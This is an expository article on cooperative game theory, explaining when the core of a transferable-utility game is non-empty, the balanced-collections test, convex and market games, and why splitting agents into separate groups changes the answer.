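# When the core of a transferable-utility game is non-empty, and why splitting agents into groups can leave it empty

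## Groups, payments and the core

A transferable-utility game is a mathematical model of cooperation that lists, for every group that a given set of people could form, the total money the group could earn on its own. Economists use these games to study markets, firms, clubs and other arrangements in which people earn more together than apart and have to divide the proceeds. The core is the set of divisions that no group can beat by leaving and working on its own. It may contain many divisions, exactly one, or none. If the core is empty, then however the people divide the money, some group could do better by leaving.

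Suppose a job pays 1 and takes two people, and Ann, Ben and Carla are available. Any two of them can earn 1 together, one alone earns 0, and all three together still earn only 1. If Ann and Ben do the job and split the money evenly, Carla gets nothing. She can offer Ben 0.6 and keep 0.4, and both of them gain. Ann now has nothing, but she can win Carla over with an even split. Ben is then left out and can offer Ann 0.6. The bidding can go on indefinitely. An equal three-way split does not stop it, because any two people would receive 2/3 between them and could earn 1 by themselves.

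A game consists of a finite set N of agents and a value function v. For every group S of agents, v(S) is the total money its members can earn without anyone else, and the empty group earns 0. (Much of the literature calls a group a "coalition" and v the "characteristic function".) A division of payoffs x gives each agent i an amount xᵢ, and x(S) is the sum of the amounts given to the members of S. A group S *blocks* x if v(S) > x(S), that is, if its members could earn more on their own than they receive in total. The *core* is the set of divisions that the agents can afford, meaning x(N) ≤ v(N), and that no group blocks, meaning x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S. Since N is itself a group, these conditions imply x(N) = v(N).

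For Ann, Ben and Carla, three of these conditions concern pairs:

x(Ann) + x(Ben) ≥ 1
x(Ben) + x(Carla) ≥ 1
x(Ann) + x(Carla) ≥ 1

Each person appears in two of the three lines. Adding the lines therefore gives twice the total payout on the left and 3 on the right, so the total payout must be at least 1.5. Only 1 is available, so the core is empty.

The argument compares totals and ignores how a group would share its earnings. It can do so because utility is *transferable*, meaning that the members of a group can divide its earnings in any way and one unit is worth the same to each of them. If a pair receives 0.9 and could earn 1, its members can leave, split the extra 0.1, and both come out ahead. Without transferable utility, a single number no longer describes what a group can achieve. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, replaced the number v(S) with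 a set of possible payoff lists and defined the core for that wider class of games.

The size of the core depends on how much the pairs can earn. Shapley and Shubik (1963), in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, worked through the three-person game with every amount tripled, along with variants in which the group of three still earns 3 but the pairs earn less. When each pair earns 3, the core is empty. At 2 it contains only the equal division (1, 1, 1), and at 1 it is a large hexagon of divisions around that point. When the pairs earn nothing, the core contains every division of the 3 units that gives nobody a negative amount. In these symmetric cases, the core is non-empty when the group of three earns at least as much per head as a pair. The group of three earns 1 per head, while the pairs earn 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 in the four cases. Shapley and Shubik drew a rule of thumb from this,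 which they admitted was vague, that the more power middle-sized groups have, the narrower the range of outcomes.

### One group or several

Under the definition above, the agents divide v(N), as though everyone worked in one group. This suits a town sharing the cost of a water system, but not people who share rooms in pairs or crews who go out in separate vans. The literature uses "core" for both situations, and a game's core can be empty in one sense and non-empty in the other.

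In the single-group setting, all agents stay together and share v(N), and smaller groups matter only because they could leave. In the separate-groups setting, the agents divide into groups, with each agent in exactly one group. Such a division is a *partition* of N. The most the agents can earn this way is the *partition value*, the largest sum v(S₁) + v(S₂) + … over all partitions of N.

Suppose four people can earn money only in pairs, 1 per pair, and a group of any other size earns 0. In the single-group setting, v(N) = 0, so the four have nothing to divide, any pair can do better on its own, and the core is empty. In the separate-groups setting, the four form two pairs, earn 2 in total, and take 1/2 each, a division that no group blocks. The value function is the same in both settings, so the statement "the core is empty" is ambiguous unless the setting is specified.

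Aumann and Dreze's *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974) systematically studied games in which agents are split into separate groups. It fixed a partition of the agents and required each group to pay its own members exactly what the group earns, with no payments between groups. Any set of agents may still block, including one drawn from several groups.

Banning payments between groups does not change the core. If no group blocks a given division of the partition value, then in any partition that earns that value, each group receives at least what it earns. The payments add up to exactly what all the groups earn, so each group receives exactly its own earnings and no money moves between groups. A partition that earns less than the partition value cannot support a stable division, because the groups of a better partition could together earn more than everyone is being paid. At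 least one of those groups could then earn more than its own members receive, so it would block.

Changing the value function turns the separate-groups setting into the single-group one. A value function is *superadditive* if two groups with no member in common never earn less by merging than they earn apart: v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). Given any v, let v̂(S) be the most that the members of S can earn by splitting among themselves in the best way. This function, called the superadditive cover of v, is superadditive because the best split of S and the best split of T together make one possible split of S ∪ T. Its value for the whole population, v̂(N), is the partition value. The change creates no new reasons to leave, because if S can earn more than its payment by splitting into parts, at least one part can already earn more than its own payment under v. Aumann and Dreze proved that whenever the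 core for a fixed partition is non-empty, it equals the ordinary core of v̂. For the four people above, replacing v by v̂ raises the value of N from 0 to 2 and removes the contradiction. The game of Ann, Ben and Carla is already superadditive, so its core is empty in both settings.

Shapley and Shubik built superadditivity into the definition of a game. Aumann gave the usual reason, that two separate groups can achieve together whatever they can achieve apart. Aumann and Dreze found this reason less compelling than it looks, because acting together can be costly or illegal, and sharing the proceeds can change how people behave. In their example, two independent farmers merge and pool their income, and each then works less carefully, so output falls. A value function that is not superadditive can describe such cases. It gives what a group earns as one working unit, while v̂ gives what the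 same people earn if they are free to work in several units.

Two definitions of the core also agree when a game is superadditive. Shapley and Shubik call a division *dominated* if every member of some group would get more in another division and the group can earn enough alone to pay its members those larger shares. Their core is the set of undominated divisions. If a group S blocks x in a superadditive game, it can split v(S) so that each member gets more than in x, and enough of v(N) remains to pay every outsider what they could earn alone. This new division dominates x, so both definitions give the same set.

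### Types, replication and two senses of "unlimited copies"

Two agents i and j are substitutes if either can replace the other in any group without changing the group's value, that is, if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every group S that contains neither. A *type* is a class of agents who are all substitutes for one another. Ann, Ben and Carla belong to one type. *Large Games and Economies with Effective Small Groups* (Wooders 1994) uses an example with two types, cooks and helpers. One cook and two helpers can make a cake worth $10. Four cooks can also make one without helpers, a helper alone makes a cookie worth $1, and a cook alone makes nothing. A group's earnings depend only on how many cooks and helpers it contains, and a large group earns the most it can by splitting into such teams. Two cooks and five helpers make two cakes and a cookie, worth $21.

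*Replication* multiplies the number of agents of every type by the same whole number. Replicating a population of one cook and two helpers three times gives three cooks and six helpers. The definition also needs a rule for what groups larger than the original population can earn. For one of her results, Wooders replicates the value function along with the people, so the payoffs in the original game determine what every group in the enlarged game can earn. A copy of a cook can do what the original cook could do, and size by itself brings no new gains. The rule matters because size does bring gains in other games. If a group of n people earns n², as in her example of a public good where "the more, the merrier" holds, earnings per head grow without limit as the population grows.

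"Unlimited copies" can also mean copies of the resources groups use, such as rooms, vans, ovens or tasks. Suppose that four people face a single job, which takes two people and pays 1, and that any pair could leave and take it. Every pair then demands at least 1, which requires a total of 2, but only 1 is available, so the core is empty. With a second job, two pairs can work and everyone can have half, so the core is non-empty. The partition value is also wrong when there is only one job, because adding the earnings of two pairs counts that job twice. The formula is correct only if one group's work doesn't reduce what another group can use, which unlimited copies of resources guarantee.

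Extra jobs do nothing for Ann, Ben and Carla. Even with a thousand jobs on offer, the three complete only one, because each job takes two people and a second would need a fourth person. The phrase may therefore mean copies of the agents, which do help. Replicating the three people once gives six, who form three pairs, earn 3 units in total and take half a unit each. No group blocks this split, because no group can earn more than half a unit per member.

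The number of copies of the population needed for a non-empty core depends on the size of the groups. With five of Wooders's cooks, no helpers and plenty of ovens, one team of four makes a cake and one cook is idle. In the core, every possible team of four must receive at least $10. There are five such teams and each cook belongs to four of them, so four times the total payout must be at least $50. The total payout must therefore be at least $12.50, but one cake brings in only $10, so the core is empty. With ten cooks, two are idle and the core is still empty. With twenty cooks, five teams form and each cook gets $2.50, which is a stable division. Unlimited copies can therefore guarantee a stable division when the cooks are copied, but not when only the ovens are.

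All of this assumes that each person works in only one group, which is sometimes unrealistic. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (2014) drops this assumption. In its threshold task games, agents pool resources to complete tasks, and one agent may contribute to several tasks at the same time.

### Where the core comes from

The idea of the core is older than game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth imagined Robinson Crusoe bargaining with Friday over wages and labour. Most contracts between the two could be changed in a way that both would welcome. The rest form a line, which Edgeworth named the contract-curve, along which one man can gain only if the other loses. For larger numbers of people he introduced "recontract", in which some parties to a deal make a new one without the consent of the rest, as an auctioneer does when he drops one bidder for a higher one.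 He called an arrangement that no recontracting could change a *final settlement*, which is very nearly a division that no group blocks. Edgeworth argued that there are fewer final settlements as the number of competitors grows, until competition alone determines the terms of trade.

Game theorists arrived at the same idea in the 1950s, but who deserves the credit is disputed. Aumann wrote that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of the field, had already used the core and that Donald Gillies first defined it explicitly. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that the first definition was Shapley's, in 1955, and that Gillies's papers of 1953 and 1959 did not contain it. Blume, in *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions*, traces the core to a 1952 paper by Shapley and to Gillies's thesis. Writers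 commonly credit both Gillies and Shapley.

In a 1963 memorandum, Shapley and Shubik identified Edgeworth's solution with the core and traced how it shrinks as a market is replicated, with n traders on each side. A group of k traders from one side and m from the other, with k and m nearly but not exactly equal, can improve on a point of the contract curve that lies away from the competitive outcome. As n grows, more such ratios of k to m become available, so less of the contract curve remains in the core, though the core is never empty.

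Five years later Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, explained why it was never empty. They considered markets with money and perfectly divisible goods, in which each trader's utility function is continuous and concave (roughly, each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before). Every such market has a non-empty core, and so does the market formed by any subset of its traders. The game of Ann, Ben and Carla therefore cannot arise from such a market. They also proved the converse, that any game in which the whole population and every subgroup have non-empty cores arises from some market of this kind.

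Edgeworth had already considered a market in which people, unlike goods, cannot be divided. In his market of masters and servants, "no man can serve two masters" and no master employs more than one man. He concluded that competition would leave the terms unsettled, with too many possible final settlements, however many masters and servants there were. Every group in his market joins a master to a servant, whereas Ann, Ben and Carla may each pair with either of the others and have no final settlement.

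## The exact test: balanced collections of groups

Adding up three conditions in which each person appears twice is enough to show that Ann, Ben and Carla have no stable division. A similar argument works for every game with an empty core. There are always some groups whose conditions, weighted so that every agent counts equally, add up to more than the agents can meet. This is the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. Olga Bondareva, then a doctoral student in the Soviet Union, proved it in the early 1960s and published it in Russian. Shapley found it independently and published it in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

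A *balanced collection* is a set of groups with positive weights such that, for every agent, the weights of the groups containing that agent add up to 1. The pairs Ann–Ben, Ben–Carla and Ann–Carla form one, with a weight of 1/2 each, because each person belongs to two pairs. Every partition, including the whole population N as a single group, is a balanced collection with all weights equal to 1.

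The weights can be read as shares of time. Laplace Mermoud (2024), in *On the formation of steady coalitions*, gives each agent one unit of working time, and a group that works for a fraction of a unit earns that fraction of its value. In his example, one person alone earns 0, any pair earns 0.8 and all three together earn 1. No way of splitting the three into separate groups earns more than 1. But if each person spends half their time with each of the others, every pair earns 0.4 and the total is 1.2. The *fractional value* of a game is the most the agents could earn this way, which is the largest sum λ(S₁)v(S₁) + λ(S₂)v(S₂) + … over all balanced collections, where λ(S) is the weight of group S.

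The time here is each person's working time, not time on the clock. While two of the three people work together, the third has no partner, so the three half-day shifts take a day and a half. If a timetable kept all three busy all the time, they would form some partition at every moment, so their average earnings could not exceed the partition value. The fractional value can therefore exceed what the agents can earn. It matters for stability because it equals the smallest total payment at which no group has a reason to leave.

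By the theorem, agents who share v(N) have a non-empty core if and only if v(N) is at least the fractional value. The group N is a balanced collection, so the fractional value is never below v(N), and the condition holds exactly when the two are equal. In Laplace Mermoud's example, three people have 1 to share and the fractional value is 1.2, so the core is empty.

### Why the test is exact

The proof uses linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. The lecture notes *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* give the example of maximizing 8a + 10b + 5c over non-negative numbers a, b and c, subject to 3a + 4b + 2c ≤ 7 and a + b + c ≤ 2. Choosing a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0 gives 18. Doubling both inequalities and adding them gives 8a + 10b + 6c ≤ 18, so no other choice gives more. Every linear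 programming problem has a dual, which is the problem of finding the multipliers that give the tightest bound. Here the multipliers are 2 and 2. An upper bound can never be below an achievable value, and the duality theorem adds that the best bound equals the best achievable value, provided that each problem has at least one choice that satisfies its inequalities.

For the core, the original problem is to find the smallest total payment x(N) such that x(S) ≥ v(S) for every group S. A stable division exists exactly when the agents have at least that much to share.

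To bound the total from below, multiply the condition for each group S by a weight λ(S) that is not negative, and add the results. The payment xᵢ then appears once for every group that contains agent i, multiplied by that group's weight. If those weights add up to 1 for every agent, the left-hand side is exactly x(N), and

x(N) ≥ λ(S₁)v(S₁) + λ(S₂)v(S₂) + …

For each agent, the weights on the groups containing that agent must add up to exactly 1, rather than at most 1, because the core allows negative payments. The fractional value is the best lower bound on the total payment that such weights give. Large enough payments satisfy every group, and the single-agent groups form a balanced collection, so the payment problem and the weight problem both have admissible choices. By the duality theorem, the smallest total payment therefore equals the fractional value.

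No gap can remain. When the total payment is as small as possible, some groups receive exactly what they could earn and the others receive more. Suppose no selection of the exactly paid groups were balanced. Then, by Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, some change in the payments would lower the total without lowering what any of these groups receives. A small enough change of this kind would still give the other groups at least what they could earn, so the original total would not have been the smallest. Some of the exactly paid groups must therefore form a balanced collection, and their weighted earnings equal the total payment.

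In Laplace Mermoud's example, paying everyone 0.4 satisfies all the pairs and costs 1.2, which is also what the three half-time pairs earn. Because the two totals match, no smaller total can satisfy all the pairs, and no other way of dividing people's time among groups can earn more. The three people together earn 0.2 less than this, so an outsider would have to add 0.2 to get them to settle.

### When the agents work in separate groups

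Agents who divide into groups can share the partition value instead of v(N). The same groups might block as before, so the smallest total payment that prevents blocking is still the fractional value. Since every partition is a balanced collection, the fractional value is never below the partition value. Therefore, *the core is non-empty exactly when the partition value equals the fractional value*. All later sections use this form of the test.

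The fractional value doesn't change if we replace v by the superadditive cover v̂ of the previous section, which gives each group the most its members can earn by splitting up. This is because we can replace any group S in a balanced collection with the parts of its best split, giving each part the weight of S, and every agent's weights still add up to 1.

For Ann, Ben and Carla, the partition value is 1 and the fractional value is 1.5. For the four people who earn 1 per pair, both values are 2. For Wooders's five cooks, the partition value is $10 and the fractional value is $12.50, which comes from putting a weight of 1/4 on each possible team of four.

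*On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four companies consider working together and estimate the profit of every possible group. Companies 1 to 4 would earn 32, 25, 27 and 16 alone, all four together would earn 100, and companies 2, 3 and 4 together would earn 88. If the four must share 100, the core is empty, because company 1 alone and the other three as a group could earn 120 in total. If they may work in separate groups, the same estimates allow a stable division, in which company 1 works alone and keeps 32 while the others divide their 88 into 30, 35 and 23. Among the groups that do not form, companies 1, 2 and 3 come closest to blocking this division, since they could earn 95 together and receive 97. The partition value and the fractional value are both 120.

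### Minimal balanced collections

As stated so far, the test involves infinitely many conditions, because a balanced collection can have infinitely many sets of weights. For example, with four agents, the pairs 12, 34, 13 and 24 are balanced if 12 and 34 each get any weight t between 0 and 1 and the other two each get 1 − t. But this collection is a mixture of two partitions, {12, 34} and {13, 24}, and its earnings are a weighted average of theirs. It can't earn more than the higher-earning partition, so the test can ignore it.

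The same reduction works in general. A balanced collection is *minimal* if no smaller selection of its groups is balanced. If a collection is not minimal, we can subtract a multiple of the weights of a smaller balanced collection inside it, stopping when some group's weight reaches zero. We then rescale the remaining weights so that, for each agent, the weights of the groups containing that agent again add up to 1. The original weights are a weighted average of the smaller collection's weights and these rescaled weights, so at least one of the two gives a total value at least as high as the original. Both use fewer groups, so repeating the step leads to a minimal collection with at least the original total value. It is therefore enough to check the minimal collections.

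Each minimal collection has only one possible set of weights. If it had two, one could move in a straight line from one set through the other until some weight reached zero. The groups that still had positive weight would form a smaller balanced collection, which contradicts minimality. Conversely, a balanced collection with unique weights is minimal. Bludov and Zuev (2025), in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections*, use this argument to show that a minimal collection on n agents contains at most n groups. Its weights are the only solution to a system of linear equations in which every coefficient is 0 or 1, so they are rational numbers. The results on copying agents depend on this, because some whole number of copies turns every fractional weight into a whole number of groups.

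Three agents have six minimal balanced collections. One is N itself, which gives no condition. The other five give the complete test, with T standing for the total that the agents have to share:

v(1) + v(2) + v(3) ≤ T
v(1) + v(23) ≤ T
v(2) + v(13) ≤ T
v(3) + v(12) ≤ T
v(12) + v(13) + v(23) ≤ 2T

Each of the first four conditions requires T to be at least the earnings of one partition. All four hold automatically when T is the partition value, or when T is v(N) and the game is superadditive. In either case, three agents have a stable division exactly when the three pair values sum to at most 2T.

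Shapley and Shubik's three people share 3, so the core is non-empty only if the three pairs' earnings total at most 6. If each pair earns 3, the total is 9 and the core is empty. If each pair earns 2, the total is exactly 6 and only one division is stable. Garcia-Segador and colleagues state the general rule that a game that passes the test has exactly one division in its core if a minimal collection has as many groups as there are agents and its condition holds with equality. Each group in the collection must then receive exactly what it earns, which gives n independent equations that determine the n payments.

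With four agents, the four groups of three form a minimal collection. Each agent belongs to three of them, so each group has a weight of 1/3, and the condition is

v(123) + v(124) + v(134) + v(234) ≤ 3T.

If a job takes three people and pays 1, four people have a partition value of 1 and a fractional value of 4/3, so their core is empty. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2023) give the general pattern in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability*. If each group in a partition into s ≥ 2 groups is replaced by everyone outside it, the result is a balanced collection with weights of 1/(s − 1). Splitting three agents into individuals gives the three pairs at 1/2, and splitting four gives the four triples at 1/3, which produce the 4/3 above. Some balanced collections have unequal weights. In the collection 12, 13, 14 and 234, agent 1 spends a third of the time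 with each of the others, who spend the remaining two thirds working as a trio.

### How many conditions there are

The number of conditions grows very quickly with the number of agents. In 1965, Bezalel Peleg published a method that builds the collections for n + 1 agents from those for n. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter programmed it and ran it for up to seven agents. *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (Laplace Mermoud and Popoli, 2024) reports the counts in the last column below, which include N itself.

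| Agents | Groups | Partitions | Minimal balanced collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 42 |
| 5 | 31 | 52 | 1,292 |
| 6 | 63 | 203 | 200,214 |
| 7 | 127 | 877 | 132,422,036 |

Bludov and Zuev, and independently Garcia-Segador and colleagues, proved that the number approaches 2^(n² − n + 1)/n! for large n. Any list of n groups can be written as an n × n table, with a 1 where the agent in that row belongs to the group in that column and a 0 elsewhere. There are 2^(n²) such tables. When n is large, the balancing equations for almost all of them have exactly one solution, in which no weight is zero but some may be negative. Replacing groups by their complements changes the signs of the weights. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose which groups to replace, and exactly two of them make every weight positive. Dividing by n! accounts for the different orders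 of the same columns. The formula is far too high for small n, but Bludov and Zuev also proved bounds for every n, which put the number for ten agents between about 10¹⁷ and 10²¹.

No other choice of conditions would give a shorter list. Garcia-Segador and colleagues show that each minimal collection other than N gives a condition that the others do not imply, so some game fails only that condition.

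For a single game, it is usually better to skip the list and solve the linear programme for the smallest total payment. With seven agents, the programme has seven unknowns and 127 conditions, whereas the list has more than 132 million minimal collections. But the list depends only on the number of agents, so a computer can generate it once and reuse it for every game of that size, as Laplace Mermoud and colleagues do.

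### The test for types

When many agents are of the same type, the test needs far fewer variables. Wooders describes a group by its *profile*, the number of members it has of each type. A collection of profiles is balanced if there are positive weights that make the weighted sum of the profiles equal the profile of the whole population. The core is non-empty exactly when the partition value is at least the weighted earnings of every balanced collection, which Wooders proves with the same duality argument.

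Her version considers only divisions that pay agents of the same type equally. This does not affect whether a stable division exists, because averaging any stable division over all the ways of swapping agents of the same type gives a stable division that pays them equally. Each group then receives the average of what groups with the same profile received before, and each of those groups received at least what it could earn.

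With six of her cooks and two helpers, the best partition earns $20: one cook and both helpers make one cake, four cooks make another, and one cook is left idle. If a profile is written as (cooks, helpers), weights of 1 on (1, 2) and 5/4 on (4, 0) add up to (6, 2) and earn $22.50, so the core is empty. A weight on a profile may exceed 1 because it combines the weights of all the groups with that make-up. Paying each cook $2.50 and each helper $3.75 costs $22.50 and gives every team at least what it can earn, so $22.50 is the fractional value. The eight people can form 255 different groups, but these have only 20 different profiles.

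### Another exact test, and what neither test provides

Abe (2018), in *A New Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Nonemptiness of the Core*, gives a test that uses neither weights nor linear programming. The test first subtracts from each group's value what its members could earn alone, and assumes that no group's value is then negative. (Negative values for groups smaller than N can be set aside, since they never give anyone a reason to leave.) Abe proves that the core is non-empty exactly when the game is a sum, with positive multipliers, of games in which every group earns 0 or 1, no group earns more than N, and some agent has a veto, meaning that groups without that agent earn 0. In his example the pairs 12, 13 and 23 earn 6, 5 and 4, all three earn 9, and (5, 3, 1) is a stable division. The game splits into one part for each agent, in which that agent has a veto. Agent 1's part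 gives 5 to the pairs 12 and 13 and to N. Agent 2's part gives 1 to the pair 12, and 3 to the pair 23 and to N. Agent 3's part gives 1 to the pair 23 and to N. The parts add up to the original game, and each agent's part is worth that agent's payment. The test also shows why the game of Ann, Ben and Carla has an empty core. In a game with a veto agent, at most two of the three pairs can earn 1, so the pair values sum to at most twice the value of N, and the same holds for any sum of such games. Ann, Ben and Carla's pair values sum to three times what all of them earn together. The method does not help find a stable division, because the construction starts from one.

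Neither test makes large games easy to check. When the core is empty, at most n groups and their weights are enough to prove it, but finding those groups may take a long search. Confirming that a proposed division is stable generally requires comparing it with every group, and 30 agents can form more than a billion groups. There may be a shortcut when a short rule determines all the values, as with the cooks and helpers, but for some such rules the problem is provably hard.

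The theorem also doesn't explain why a particular game passes, which depends on the game itself. For example, the *Characterization of games with non-empty core and games with coalition structures* notes prove that the markets of Shapley and Shubik, in which traders exchange divisible goods, pass. Given any balanced collection, suppose each group trades in the way that is best for its members, and each trader then receives the weighted average of the bundles they would hold in their various groups. Together, these average bundles use exactly the goods that exist, because the weights of each trader's groups add up to 1. Since the utility functions are concave, each trader values the average bundle at least as highly as the weighted average of their values for the separate bundles. The whole market therefore earns at least as much as the balanced collection. The proof works because a trader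 can hold a bundle made of half of one bundle and half of another. In contrast, taking half of each of the pairs Ann–Ben, Ben–Carla and Ann–Carla does not give a possible way to divide the three people into groups.

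## Conditions on group values that guarantee a stable division

With more than a few agents, there are too many minimal balanced collections to check, so it helps to have simpler properties of a value function that guarantee a non-empty core. When agents work in separate groups, the function to examine is the superadditive cover v̂.

Superadditivity, which means that merging separate groups never lowers their total earnings, does not guarantee a non-empty core. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (Wolansky, 2015) gives an example in which one agent alone earns 0, any pair earns 3/4 and all three earn 1. The game is superadditive, since a pair and a single agent earn 3/4 apart and 1 together. But the three pairs, each at half weight, earn 9/8 in total, which exceeds 1, so the core is empty. Superadditivity ensures that v(N) is at least the total earnings of every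 partition, but a balanced collection of overlapping groups can still have a weighted total above v(N).

The same thing happens in a model that Wolansky studies, in which an agent's profit from serving a customer is the agent's skill times the customer's worth. A group pools its members' capacity and serves all its customers with the skill of its best member. The group and the outsiders divide the customers to maximize total profit, so the side with the more skilled best member serves the most valuable customers. Wolansky proves that this game is superadditive. Suppose three agents can each serve a third of the customers, whose worth is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the best agent has skill 3 and the second-best has skill 2, all three together earn 3/2, either pair that includes the best agent earns 4/3, and the other pair earns 4/9. In a stable division, no agent can receive more than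 the total for all three minus what the other two could earn, so each of the two weaker agents receives at most 3/2 − 4/3 = 1/6. Together they receive at most 1/3, but they could earn 4/9 by leaving, so no stable division exists. With these capacities and customers, a stable division exists only if the best agent is at least twice as skilled as the second-best.

### Convex games

Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, identified a stronger condition that does guarantee a stable division, and published the result in 1971 as *Cores of Convex Games*. A game is *convex* if an agent always adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller group inside it. In symbols,

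v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

whenever T contains every member of S and agent i is outside T. An equivalent condition is that, for any two groups S and T,

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T).

The first condition implies the second. If the agents in S but not in T join S ∩ T one at a time, each adds no more value than it would if all of T were already present. The increase in value from S ∩ T to S is therefore no larger than the increase from T to S ∪ T. If S and T are disjoint, then v(S ∩ T) = 0 and the second condition is superadditivity.

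A convex game has a stable division in which the agents join one at a time, in any order, and each is paid the amount by which they raise the value of the group already there. These payments, called marginal contributions, add up to v(N). When a member of any group S joins, the earlier members of S are already present, perhaps along with other people. By convexity, the newcomer adds at least as much to everyone present as they would add to the earlier members of S alone. The amounts that the members of S would add if only S were joining, in the same order, sum to v(S). So S receives at least v(S), and no group blocks.

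For example, suppose that three agents each earn 0 alone, agents 1 and 2 earn 1 together, agents 1 and 3 earn 2, agents 2 and 3 earn 3, and all three earn 6. This game is convex. Agent 1, for instance, adds 0 alone, 1 when joining agent 2, 2 when joining agent 3, and 3 when joining both. The six possible orders give the following payments.

| Order of joining | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
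| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

All six divisions are stable, although they treat the agents very differently, and they are the corners of the core. Oyama (2023), in lecture notes also titled *Cores of Convex Games*, proves that in every convex game the corners of the core are exactly the divisions that the orders of joining produce, so the core consists of their weighted averages. The plain average over all orders is the *Shapley value*, a standard rule for dividing payoffs fairly. It therefore lies in the core of every convex game, but it may lie outside the core in other games.

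Convexity also explains why these games pass the exact test. If a balanced collection includes two groups S and T, neither of which contains the other, we can move the same amount of weight from each of them to S ∪ T and S ∩ T. Every agent's weights still add up to 1, and by convexity the total earnings do not fall. Repeating this step eventually gives a collection in which, of any two groups, one contains the other. The members of the smallest group then belong to every group in the collection and everyone else belongs to fewer, so the weights can add up to 1 for all agents only if N is the sole group. Therefore, no balanced collection can earn more than v(N).

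Many games have a non-empty core without being convex. In the version of Shapley and Shubik's three-person game where each pair earns 2 and all three earn 3, the second agent to join adds 2 and the third adds only 1, so the game is not convex. Its only stable division is (1, 1, 1), and no order of joining produces it when each agent receives the value they add. If the agents join in the order 1, 2, 3, they receive 0, 2 and 1, and agents 1 and 3 can leave and earn 2 together instead of 1.

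The three conditions become upper limits on a single number p when three agents earn 0 alone, p ≥ 0 in any pair, and 1 all together. The game is superadditive if p is at most 1, has a non-empty core if p is at most 2/3, and is convex if p is at most 1/2. With Wolansky's value of p = 3/4, the game is superadditive but has an empty core.

Convexity also tends to fail when agents work in small groups. Suppose four people can earn 1 per pair. The second person to arrive adds 1 by completing a pair, and the third adds nothing, so the superadditive cover is not convex, even though giving each person half a unit is a stable division. In general, when teams have a fixed size, a newcomer adds a lot if they complete a team and little if they arrive just after one is complete.

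### Markets for divisible goods

A game is *totally balanced* if the core is non-empty for the whole population and for every subgroup treated as its own game. This condition is weaker than convexity. Every convex game is totally balanced, because removing agents leaves a convex game. The markets of the previous section, with divisible goods and concave utility, are also totally balanced, because a subgroup of traders with its own goods is a smaller market of the same kind.

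A game can have a non-empty core without being totally balanced. Shapley and Shubik give an example with four people, which amounts to adding a fourth person, Dan, to the game of Ann, Ben and Carla. Any two of the original three still earn 1, and a pair that includes Dan earns 0. Any three earn 1, and all four earn 2. Paying everyone half a unit is stable. But without Dan, the other three are left with the original game, which has an empty core, so the four-person game is not totally balanced. It therefore cannot arise from any market with divisible goods and concave utility.

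The averaging argument proves that a market's core is non-empty, but it does not show which payments are stable. Shapley and Shubik have another proof that uses prices to find them. It starts by allocating the goods so that the traders' total utility is as high as possible. Because the utility functions are concave, there are prices at which no trader would gain by buying or selling any more. Each trader receives the utility of their final bundle, plus the value of the goods they sold, minus the cost of the goods they bought. If some traders leave and share their own goods in the best way, none of them would prefer their new bundle to the one they had, after subtracting what each bundle costs at the original prices. When these comparisons are added up over the group, the prices cancel, because its members now hold only goods that they brought themselves. The group therefore earned at least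 as much in the full market as it can earn alone.

These payments depend on the market, and many markets can have the same value function. Shapley and Shubik (1975) prove in *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games* that, for any division in the core of a market game, some market with the same value function has that division as its only competitive outcome. So group values alone do not determine which stable division would result from market prices.

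Shapley and Shubik's 1968 paper also shows how to build a market for any totally balanced game. Each agent owns one unit of a personal good, such as their working day. Every agent's utility for a bundle of days is the most those days could earn if divided among groups, with part-time work paid in proportion.

The function is concave because doubling a bundle doubles what it can earn, and two bundles combined can earn at least as much as they earn apart, since the owner can still carry out both original plans. The most a group can earn by pooling its members' days is therefore what the whole pool is worth, and no way of dividing the days among members earns more. That amount is the group's fractional value, calculated using only groups of its own members. It equals v(S) exactly when the core of the game restricted to S is non-empty. If this holds for every group, the market reproduces the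 game.

For Ann, Ben and Carla, the construction gives a market where the three earn their fractional value of 3/2 instead of 1. Shapley and Shubik call the value function of this market the *cover* of the original game. If a game has a non-empty core, its cover has the same core. Every non-empty core is therefore the core of some market, even if the original game is not totally balanced. In the example with Dan, the cover raises the value of the group of Ann, Ben and Carla from 1 to 3/2. This gives them no new reason to leave, because any division that gives each of their pairs at least its value already gives the three at least 3/2 in total.

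Total balancedness guarantees less than convexity does about the *stable set*, an older solution concept from von Neumann and Morgenstern. A stable set is a set of divisions, none of which dominates another, that together dominate every division outside the set. Shapley proved that a convex game has exactly one stable set, which is its core. Shapley and Shubik used a game found by William Lucas to construct a market with ten traders and ten goods that has a non-empty core but no stable set.

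### Pooled resources

Owen (1975), in *On the core of linear production games*, studied agents who pool their resources to make products and sell them at fixed market prices. Each unit of a product uses a fixed amount of each resource, and agents can make any fraction of a unit. A group's value is the most it can earn with its members' resources, which is the optimal value of a linear programme.

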